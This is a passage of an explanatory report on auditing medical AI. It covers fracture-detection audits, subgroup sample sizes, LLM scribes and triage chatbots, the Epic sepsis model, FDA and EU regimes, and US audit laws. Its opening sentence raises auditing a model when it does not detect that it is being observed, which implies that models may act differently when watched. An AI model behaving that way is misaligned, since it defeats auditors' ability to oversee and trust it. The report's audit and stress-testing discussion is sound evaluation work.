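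Chiodo goes further and wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and took part in the study, objects that random samples of real use do not let auditors anticipate new problems.

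## How to audit a medical AI system, step by step

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts Raji and colleagues' internal audit procedure to medical AI systems that detect, classify or predict disease. The auditor asks what the worst mistake the system could make is. Either the developer or a hospital can carry out the audit. The developer can change the model, but a hospital can usually change only how its staff use it.

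Their main example is a real audit of software that looks for hip fractures on X-rays. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, tested the software on 200 X-rays with a fracture and 200 without, all from the emergency department of the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. The software did better than each of the 13 doctors who read the same images. The team had built the software, so they had full access to it but were not independent.

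### Sensitivity, specificity and calibration

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a system correctly identifies. The software found 191 of the 200 fractures, a sensitivity of 95.5%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the system correctly clears, here 199 of 200, or 99.5%. The software gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1 and reports a fracture if the score reaches a set threshold. Both figures depend on this threshold, because lowering it catches more fractures but also causes more false alarms.

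A threshold that works in one hospital may fail in another. When the researchers tried the software on 81 X-rays from Stanford University's hospital in California, it missed 10 of 40 fractures. Sensitivity fell to 75%, which they judged would make the software unusable there. It still ranked fractures above healthy hips almost as reliably as before. The usual measure of ranking, the chance that a random fracture scores higher than a random healthy hip, fell only from 0.994 to 0.980. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 brought sensitivity back to about 97% but left specificity at 88%. Oakden-Rayner (2022) admits in a doctoral thesis that the team had no reasonable explanation for the shift. A hospital therefore needs to test such software on its own patients, even if the published ranking score is excellent.

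Calibration concerns systems that predict a risk. If a well-calibrated system predicts a 20% risk of kidney injury for each of 100 patients, about 20 of them will develop it. If 40 do, the system underestimates the risk, though it may still correctly rank patients from lowest to highest risk. *Toward universal representations of the living* cites kidney injury models that kept their ability to rank patients while their calibration steadily worsened, so auditors have to check calibration repeatedly.

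### From the clinical task to a ranked list of risks

The audit begins with the system's intended use and intended impact. The hip software was meant to detect fractures of the upper thigh bone. Staff would then admit the patient to an orthopaedic team and order further scans if necessary. The intended impact was faster surgery, fewer unnecessary scans and better health. Liu and colleagues also ask auditors to name any outcome that should never happen, comparable to operating on the wrong limb.

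The statement of intended use should list the kinds of patients the system cannot handle. The hip software does not work on hips with metal implants, and the researchers had removed 18,981 such images, more than a quarter of the original hip X-rays. The hiring company's script also dropped difficult cases, but the hip researchers reported the exclusion, and the software can recognise implants and set those images aside.

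Next, the auditor maps how data moves through the system and how the patient moves through the hospital. The data map shows where a poor image or a processing step could cause an error. The patient map shows who might notice the error and what would happen to the patient if nobody did. The auditor uses both maps to list possible failures, as in the failure modes and effects analysis that Raji and colleagues borrowed from engineering.

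In the hip audit, the auditors ranked failures by scoring each from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and a frequency of 4 meant several times a day. Many such analyses also score how easily staff would detect each failure, but the auditors left this out because most of the failures were hard to detect. The scores combine into a "risk priority number". If the auditor multiplies them, a deadly failure that happens at most once in six months scores 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a trivial one that happens several times a day. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using the number only to decide what to examine first, and warn against treating it as a measure of safety.

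The auditor then collects the datasheet, the model version, earlier test results and a diagram of the data's path from the scanner to the model, including any discarded images. Liu and colleagues give the training data itself a low priority, because a model can make almost no errors on its training data and still fail on new patients. They also think a hospital learns most of what it needs by running its own cases through the system. Casper and colleagues want much deeper access to frontier models, but their auditors are looking for hidden abilities and deliberate attacks, whereas a hospital mainly wants to know about errors on its ordinary patients.

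### Error analysis, subgroup tests and adversarial tests

In exploratory error analysis, an expert reviews every error and looks for patterns. A radiologist reviewed the hip software's ten errors and noticed that several involved abnormal bones. The team then rechecked all 400 images and found six that showed either Paget's disease, which disturbs the structure of bone, or a badly deformed hip joint. The software had misread three of the six, an error rate of 50% against 2.5% overall. It had also missed a fracture that a person would find obvious because the broken bone had shifted so far.

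Three errors in only six cases are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. The researchers also picked out this group because they had seen errors in it, so the same images cannot confirm the pattern. Error analysis can only provide leads for further testing, and the researchers present the pattern as one.

Subgroup testing measures performance separately for different groups of people or cases, which the auditor ideally chooses in advance. Age, sex, ethnicity and hospital are easy to use because researchers often record them already. Liu and colleagues give the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease. Its specificity was 73.3% in two population studies in Singapore and 92.2% at an eye hospital, so it would send a much larger share of healthy people for unnecessary examinations in some settings than in others.

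Auditors need to understand the clinical task to identify other subgroups. One model that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had a ranking score of 0.94 for patients with a chest drain but only 0.77 for those without. The model had partly learned to recognise the drain, which is a treatment for a collapsed lung, and it did worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Hospitals rarely record whether an X-ray shows a drain, so someone has to label the images. The ranked list of risks helps the auditor decide which labels are worth the effort.

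In adversarial testing, the auditor deliberately changes the input or gathers cases likely to make the system fail. Researchers used several such methods on a model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They found that the letters marking the left or right side of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders could mislead the model, though neither is related to the disease. Hospitals seldom face an attacker who alters X-rays, so in medicine these tests mainly simulate the worst cases that might occur naturally.

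Later researchers have tried to rely less on experts' judgment. *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* proposes searching the data for groups on which a model may underperform, including groups nobody defined beforehand. *Toward universal representations of the living* suggests training a second model to predict which hospital an X-ray came from, using only the first model's internal representation of the image. If the predictions are accurate, the first model has picked up features of the hospital and may be using them as a shortcut.

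*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, recommends setting a minimum performance for each subgroup in advance and withholding the system from any group in which it performs below that minimum. It also recommends checking calibration by subgroup, because a model can rank patients equally well in two groups while underestimating the risk in one of them. Only one of the reviewed studies reported subgroup results in the recommended way, and none had set a minimum.

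### What developers and hospitals do with the findings

The developer can retrain the model with more examples of the cases it gets wrong, change the threshold or narrow the intended use. Large changes may need a regulator's approval. The hospital can require a doctor to check the output, standardise how staff take the images, stop using the system for certain patients or stop using it altogether. For the hip software, the auditors proposed monitoring false alarms in patients with deformed hips, and excluding those patients if further cases confirmed the problem.

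Excluding a group of patients works only if staff can recognise them before the software reads the image. Liu and colleagues also worry that exclusion could create a two-tier service, with some groups always receiving inferior care. Withdrawing a system can also do harm if the older way of working was worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers agree beforehand on a "hard stop", a minimum performance below which the hospital immediately stops using the system. Agreeing early spares staff from arguing about the limit after something has gone wrong.

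Liu and colleagues want hospitals and developers to share their findings with each other. Hospitals see errors in daily use that the developer cannot see, and the developer knows about updates and about weaknesses that other customers have reported. Hospitals should also report near misses, because another hospital may lack the safeguard that prevented the harm. The final report includes the test results, the ranked risks, the decisions and a date for the next audit.

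### How many patients a subgroup test needs

Suppose a system detects 90% of cases of a disease in one group of patients and 80% in another. A small test could easily miss this gap. Researchers usually design a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of finding one where none exists (the two-sided 5% level). The number of patients with the disease needed in each group is then:

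n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities, 0.9 and 0.8, and p̄ is their average, 0.85. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The first term in the brackets is 1.96 × √0.255, or about 0.99, and the second is 0.84 × √0.25, or 0.42. The square of their sum is about 1.99. Dividing this by 0.1², or 0.01, gives 199 patients.

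All 199 must have the disease, because people without it reveal nothing about sensitivity. If 2% of people have the disease, the auditor has to screen 199 ÷ 0.02 = 9,950 people in each group. Smaller gaps need far more:

| Sensitivities to tell apart | Patients with the disease in each group | People to screen in each group at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 199 | 9,950 |
| 90% and 85% | 686 | 34,300 |
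| 90% and 80%, as one of 20 comparisons | 380 | 19,000 |

Rare subgroups make this much harder. If a group makes up 5% of the population, an auditor who screens everyone who comes in needs about 199,000 people to reach 9,950 from that group. Collecting confirmed cases from hospital records is usually more practical. The hip researchers did this when they selected 200 fractures from one hospital's X-rays, in which 14% of hips were fractured. For a rare subgroup, the auditor may need the records of several hospitals. But records contain only the cases that somebody eventually diagnosed, so a system may look better on them than it would in practice.

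Another option is to compare the small group with a fixed minimum instead of a second group. If the system's true sensitivity is 80%, testing whether it falls below a 90% minimum takes about 86 patients with the disease. An auditor who can't find that many can report the result with its range of uncertainty, and a wide range will show that it isn't yet known how well the system works for those patients. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes both sizing a study to get precise subgroup results and simply reporting the ranges.

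### When a test finds no failures

An auditor who sees no failures in 300 independent tests can conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than about 1%, but not that it is zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. More generally, zero failures in n tests still allow a failure rate of up to about 3 ÷ n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. To show that a fatal error happens less than once in 10,000 cases, an auditor would need about 30,000 tests without one. For a rare subgroup with only 20 patients, a perfect result still allows a failure rate of up to about 14%.

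The tests must also be independent. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's health assistant written cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care. For strokes and three other classic emergencies, it chose the emergency department in all 128 answers. Those answers came from only four scenarios, which the researchers had varied by details such as the patient's race and sex. If the answers were independent, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than about 2.3%. But if every version of a scenario succeeds or fails together, the auditor has only four tests, and four successes still allow a failure rate of about 53%.

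### Testing many subgroups at once

If a system works equally well for everyone, an auditor who makes 20 independent subgroup comparisons at the 5% significance level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm. The auditor can keep false alarms rare by using a stricter threshold for each comparison (5% divided by 20, or 0.25%), but would then need 380 patients per group instead of 199 to detect real gaps as reliably.

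Ramaswamy and colleagues made such a correction for eight comparisons, and one effect remained. When the message contained a remark that might sway the judgement, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of borderline cases, compared with 3.3% without it. They found no significant effect of race. In cases that needed prompt care, the system underestimated the urgency in 17.0% of answers for Black patients and 14.3% when the message did not mention race. The uncertainty range for the odds of such an error ran from about half as high for Black patients to more than seven times as high, so the result does not establish that the system treats the two alike.

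Liu and colleagues use subgroup results to look for patients who may be at risk, to be followed by a larger test. This suits safety work because dismissing a real gap can harm patients, while checking a false alarm only takes the auditor some time. An auditor can follow up weak signals from the first round, then apply the strict correction for multiple comparisons in a second round with new patients. The report should list every subgroup tested so that readers can judge how surprising the worst result is.

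### Language models that write clinical notes

An X-ray model's answer is right or wrong, but a clinical note can contain 30 accurate details and one error, and also omit something important. The auditor has to define what counts as an error and decide how much each one matters before counting them.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) did this for an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. The scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used it for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for four kinds of error. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it.

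| Kind of error | Share of the 356 notes |
|---|---|
| The draft left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% |
| The draft contained something that nobody had said (a hallucination) | 11.5% |
| The draft wrongly included or misattributed something that somebody had said | 9.3% |
| The draft might cause unfair treatment of a vulnerable group | 1.1% |

Most errors were minor, such as leaving out a food supplement, but 5.3% of the notes contained an error rated 4 or 5. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another wrongly told a patient to continue the current dose of a diabetes drug.

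The doctors were volunteers who judged notes of their own consultations, usually from memory a few hours later. They did not compare the drafts with recordings, so they may not have noticed when a draft left out something they had also forgotten. The figure for bias is especially weak because a doctor can spot an offensive phrase in one note, but would need many notes to see that the scribe leaves out more of what some groups of patients say.

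The hallucination rate also depends on whether an audit counts sentences or notes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences in which 1.47% were hallucinated. If those hallucinations were spread at random, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one, which is a higher rate than 11.5% of notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, quotes hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6% in studies of medical summaries and cites a review in which only one of 30 such studies analysed the risk to patients.

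Audits of note-writing systems need a human baseline too. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, auditors found six omissions in 50 drafts. Six doctors had also written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item, so the omissions were probably less serious than they seem from the raw count. The auditors also found a splint and a dressing in the drafts that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted this error, but the least experienced one left it in.

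### Whether doctors catch the errors

Hospitals rely on doctors to correct the drafts, so an audit also has to cover the doctors' checking. At Davis, doctors changed nothing in 14.9% of the 960 notes for which the supplier provided editing data, though some of those drafts were presumably correct. Taylor and colleagues do not report how many serious errors reached the patients' records, which is what a hospital most needs to know. They suggest watching the share of unedited notes over time, since a rise could mean that doctors are reading less carefully.

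A doctor's check also helps less if the doctor and the model tend to fail on the same patients. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes a "paired-error audit", in which doctors record their diagnosis and plan before seeing the model's answer. In its invented example of 1,000 cases, the doctor is wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. Both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice the 0.7% expected if their errors were unrelated. The hospital should then repeat the audit with doctors who can see the model's answer, because some will abandon a correct diagnosis when the model disagrees.

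### Language models that give medical advice

A patient who asks a chatbot for advice may have no doctor to check the answer, and the auditor cannot predict how the patient will phrase the question. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health with 60 written cases in 16 versions each. In the two scenarios that they counted as clear emergencies in the main test, 33 of 64 answers (52%) told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department at once. Of those 33 answers, 28 were about a worsening asthma attack and five were about a dangerous complication of diabetes. The 52% is therefore weak evidence about emergencies in general, but the asthma result is a serious failure that a developer could investigate. According to Pulse, a British news site for doctors, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

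In the test, the model had to choose a letter from A to D and could not ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much such rules affect results. They used other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. On an asthma case of their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely.

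On the original cases, however, free text made the results look worse. Across six models, 17% of answers to emergency cases were scored as not urgent enough with the original format, compared with 50% with free text. All of the free-text failures advised same-day care, which the graders recorded as "within 24 to 48 hours" because that was the closest option on the scale. The graders were two language models, and in a sample weighted towards difficult answers, a doctor agreed with both on only 4 of 23. Chatbot auditors should therefore test several formats, have clinicians check the grading and publish the full answers along with the scores.

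Adversarial tests of language models change the patient's story instead of the image. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven models 240 cases. All the models did well on the clean versions, but their results diverged sharply when the researchers made the accounts more like real patients' accounts. Compressed versions of models seldom changed their answers, but their performance had collapsed. A model that is wrong both times counts as stable, so auditors have to measure stability and accuracy together.

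Details that should make no difference can also change the advice. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of six clinical language models, adding demographic information changed the answer in 20.3% of comparisons. Some of those changes may be chance, so an auditor should first repeat the unchanged question to see how often the answer varies. Automatic scoring is quick enough for thousands of such repeats, but it misses some dangerous answers. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026), clinicians who reviewed answers consistently found failures that it had missed, particularly where fluent wording hid a missing safety step.

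## Who audits AI in healthcare

Only its developers audited the hip-fracture software described in the previous section. Up to four kinds of organisation may examine such software before a hospital relies on it, but none of them oversees the whole sequence of examinations.

| Who | Main evidence | What they can establish | What they can do about a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Training data, code, all test results | The software works on the data the company collected | Change the software |
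| Regulator or notified body | The manufacturer's submission, inspections of its quality system | The evidence supports the claimed use | Refuse, restrict or withdraw permission to sell |
| Outside laboratory | The software, patient data from several hospitals | The software works on patients the company has not seen | Report it to buyers or regulators |
| Hospital | Its own patients' records, its staff's reactions | The software works in this hospital | Change how staff use it, or switch it off |

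Suppose a company wants to sell the hip software. It defines the intended use, excludes hips with metal implants and reports the Adelaide results, in which the software found 95.5% of fractures. A regulator checks whether those results support the company's claim and would probably ask for images from other hospitals. An outside laboratory could run the software on X-rays the company has never had. If they resembled the Stanford images, the laboratory would find that the software missed a quarter of the fractures at the company's threshold. The hospital then tests the software on its own X-rays and repeats the test after it buys a new X-ray machine. If the threshold is wrong for its patients, the hospital may have to ask the company to change it, because the threshold can be part of the product the regulator authorised.

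Few tools go through all four reviews. Outside laboratories are mostly still a proposal, and much of the prediction software in US hospitals never reaches a regulator.

### How the FDA reviews devices and updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in class II and reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The hip software could use this route because the FDA has authorised fracture-detection software before. If no comparable device exists and the risk is low or moderate, the manufacturer can request a De Novo classification. The FDA then defines a new type of device and sets "special controls", which later devices of that type must also meet. High-risk devices in class III need premarket approval, which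 usually requires clinical trials.

*FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (The Priority Review, 2026) lists two recent orders that set special controls for software. One is for software that predicts how tissue will respond to ablation, a treatment that destroys diseased tissue. The other is for software that analyses pictures from a camera the patient swallows, and its controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. Both classifications date from December 2023 and were added to the federal code through these orders.

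FDA reviewers can demand more data, but they normally judge tests that the manufacturer designed and ran. A new product can also meet the equivalence standard by matching an older one, even if neither has been shown to improve patients' health.

A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that its makers want to retrain often. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out the data, tests and pass marks for each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The company can then make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

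For example, the hip company might plan to retrain its model on images from new X-ray machines and release the update only if sensitivity stays above 95% on a reserved set of images. Extending the software to hips with metal implants would probably need a new submission, because it would change which patients the software is intended for. The FDA reviews the update plan in advance, but the manufacturer checks each update, so a weak test in the plan could let through a series of bad updates.

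Some software falls outside this system. US law exempts certain decision-support tools for clinicians if, among other conditions, the tool does not analyse medical images and the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. Rules for generative AI are also unsettled. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 on the technology's "unique risks" in patient care. The FDA uses such papers to gather comments, and they impose no duties.

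Once a device is on sale, the FDA relies heavily on reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Staff may not realise that software contributed to a missed diagnosis, so they may never report it. ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, opened its reporting network to AI-related risks in August, as Taylor (2026) describes in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is now looking for hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in use. ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, advised buyers to agree on how to notice when a device goes wrong and who has the authority to switch it off.

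### Notified bodies in Europe

In the EU, the manufacturer of a medium- or high-risk medical device chooses and pays a notified body to assess the device. Notified bodies are private organisations that national authorities have designated for this work. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally belongs at least to class IIa, which requires such an assessment. The class rises with the harm that a wrong decision could cause. The hip software would probably be in class IIb, because a missed fracture can seriously worsen a patient's condition.

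On the usual route, the notified body audits the company's quality management system, including how it controls design changes, handles complaints and corrects faults. It also examines the technical file, which contains the intended use, risk analysis, software tests and clinical evaluation. It assesses the file of every class III device, but for many devices in classes IIa and IIb it can examine the files of a representative sample. A company with a range of similar products may therefore hold a certificate for software whose file the notified body has not yet read in full.

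The regulation also requires surveillance audits at least once a year and an unannounced audit at least once every five years. Manufacturers must tell their notified body about planned substantial changes. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening several of these rules, including the five-year limit on certificates. The AI Act's additional duties for high-risk AI in regulated products do not apply until 2028, so AI medical devices currently enter the EU market under the device rules.

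The notified body examines more of the company than an FDA reviewer usually does for a 510(k) submission, because the FDA inspects most factories separately. Neither review shows how well the software will work in a particular hospital.

### The US disclosure rule that ends in December

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) issued the most detailed US disclosure rule for prediction tools built into electronic health records. ONC certifies health-record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, the rule, known as HTI-1, has required developers who include a predictive tool in certified software to give users 31 "source attributes", including the tool's funding, intended use, validation and performance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists descriptions of the training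 and test data and the uses for which a tool is unsuitable.

ONC has decided to remove this requirement and the related duty to manage the tools' risks. The new rule, HTI-5, takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Department of Health and Human Services*. Both duties formally remain in force until then.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the change, summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, compliance was expensive, and ONC considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. Most commenters on the proposal opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the main readers were hospital committees and purchasing staff, who decide whether to adopt a tool. This objection is persuasive, because auditors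 need information about training data even if doctors treating patients do not. Many of these tools also fall outside FDA review, so a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to require them in its contracts.

In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria. The final rule removed 14, but it still removed the AI disclosure requirements.

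Purchasers can also audit suppliers after signing a contract. Medicare's WISeR pilot uses AI to help decide whether to authorise treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that Medicare's administrators sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers in the first three months, over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians then approved more than half of the rest, raising the total to 84%. The public learned of this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

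### How a hospital tests a tool

Hospitals can validate a tool locally by running it on past records, then on current patients in "silent mode", with the results hidden from the staff treating them. In silent mode, the hospital can check that the software receives the right data at the right time and count how many alerts it would send. The hospital can also use these runs to choose an alert threshold that does not give nurses more false alarms than they can investigate.

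After a hospital starts using an AI tool, it needs someone to track errors, ignored alerts and changes to the software or the patient population. Monitoring is harder when the tool works, because if an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert may look like a false alarm in the records. Hospitals can partly allow for this by recording what staff did after each alert.

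### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records, released a model that repeatedly scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital, using the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The researchers compared the model's scores before the onset of sepsis with what later happened to the patients.

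The model's area under the curve, the ranking measure from the previous section, was 0.63. Random guessing would score 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients developed sepsis. The model also found few cases that doctors had overlooked. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of all sepsis cases, who had not received antibiotics in time.

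The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came partly from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the research team does not consider Epic's analysis wrong, but finds its definition, based on billing codes, too imprecise to be clinically useful. The original model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that depends on the order may come too late to help.

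A test at a single hospital could not show how the model performed elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites later outside tests with areas under the curve ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It addressed the earlier criticisms of the method and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. All four had tuned the model before using it. The researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site:

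| Health system | Area under the curve | Score needed for an alert | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site and on every measure, but about three quarters or more of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could also get poor results. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and with Michigan's threshold of 14, Emory would have had many more false alarms.

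The figure of 60% also leaves out some of the earliest cases. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, so they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. If the excluded cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

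### How many US hospitals test their tools

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed national surveys by the American Hospital Association. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI with their electronic records, up from 66% in 2023. The questions about testing went to the hospitals that used predictive AI, 1,696 in the 2023 sample and 1,587 in the 2024 sample.

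| What the hospital tested | 2023: at least a few models | 2023: most or all models | 2024: at least a few models | 2024: most or all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| Performance after launch | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 58% |

The share of hospitals that tested any of their models barely changed, but more hospitals tested most of them. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested for bias.

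Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports lower figures from another analysis of the 2023 survey, in which 61% of the hospitals had tested for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias. These figures are close to the shares above for hospitals that tested most or all of their models, so the two analyses probably differ mainly in which answers they counted.

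The survey did not measure how good the tests were, so a quick check of 20 alerts could count the same as a study of 20,000 patients. The respondent was usually the person who knew most about the hospital's technology, often its chief information officer, who may have had an incentive to present that technology favourably. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024. The researchers weighted the results to allow for this, but hospitals with poor oversight may have been less willing to answer.

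Small and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used it, compared with 86% of those in larger systems. Chang and colleagues also found that small, rural and independent hospitals that used it were less likely to test it locally.

### Shared laboratories and certification

A December 2023 paper by Nigam Shah and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA* proposed a national network of "health AI assurance laboratories". The laboratories would test AI tools on data from many kinds of patients and hospitals, publish the results and help hospitals monitor the tools. Officials from the FDA and ONC were among the co-authors. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations, planned to certify the laboratories and published a draft framework in 2024.

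Republican members of Congress opposed the plan because they worried that large companies and hospitals in the coalition could gain influence over competitors' products. For example, a university hospital that develops its own AI might test a rival's. The FDA does not require manufacturers to use such a laboratory, and the programmes that opened in 2026 mostly certify organisations.

In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, issued voluntary guidance that recommends clear responsibility for AI, protection of patients' data, checks for risk and bias, continued monitoring, staff training and confidential reporting of safety problems. The Joint Commission has since added a certification, which its leaders say is meant to work for both large health systems and small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance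 gap?*). Hackensack Meridian Health was the first health system to earn it (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*).

Other organisations are offering similar programmes. URAC, a healthcare accreditor, gave its first AI accreditations to three companies in August, according to Pennic's *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (2026). The American College of Radiology has announced a programme that covers how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI. It will start with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to Jeffries's *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (2026).

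These programmes could push hospitals to monitor each tool and name someone responsible for it. But their certificates, like others for management systems, do not show that a particular sepsis model works, so someone at the hospital still has to ask for the model's local results.

### Central or local testing

The main argument for shared laboratories is cost. If 731 hospitals validate the same sepsis model separately, each has to define sepsis, extract records and pay analysts. A laboratory could do much of this once. It could also gather data on enough patients for subgroup tests that no single hospital could run.

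Small hospitals would gain the most. The previous section's test against a 90% minimum requires 86 fractures, so a hospital that treats 30 hip fractures a year would need almost three years of records. It would also need someone qualified to confirm each diagnosis.

The second Epic study provides the best argument for local testing. Each health system had tuned the model to its own patients, so a laboratory testing only the standard version would not have tested any of the versions in use. A laboratory also cannot observe whether a hospital's blood results arrive late or its nurses ignore alerts at night. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend local validation, even though the new model did better everywhere.

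Large failures take fewer patients to detect. If the hip software really found 95.5% of fractures, it would miss about two in 40. At Stanford it missed ten, far too many to be explained by chance. A small hospital could therefore leave the subgroup tests to a shared laboratory and run the software on its 40 most recent hip fractures and a sample of healthy hips. This could reveal a badly chosen threshold before the software was used on patients, though it would not detect a modest loss of accuracy.

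## Laws and agreements that require AI audits

No US law in force requires a frontier developer to undergo an outside audit. Illinois has enacted the first such requirement, which takes effect in January 2028. Six companies promised the White House in September 2026 to hire auditors before then. The European Union already requires annual audits of the largest online platforms, but its AI Act will let most providers of high-risk AI assess themselves. New York City's audit law covers only hiring tools.

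| Regime | Who it covers | What the auditor examines | Access | What becomes public | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure | All materials "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | A summary and a redacted report | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million, later $3 million, if the fault breaks the law |
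| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Whether internal safety controls work | Left to each company and its auditor | Left to each company | A board committee should see that the company fixes the fault |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Whatever the client asks for | Left to the contract | Details of registered auditors | The auditor can face removal for misconduct, but the laws set no penalty for the client |
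| EU AI Act, outside assessment | Some biometric systems | Quality management and technical documentation | Data sets, and the model itself if other evidence is not enough | Basic details and the certificate, with exceptions for police and border control | No certificate, so no sale |
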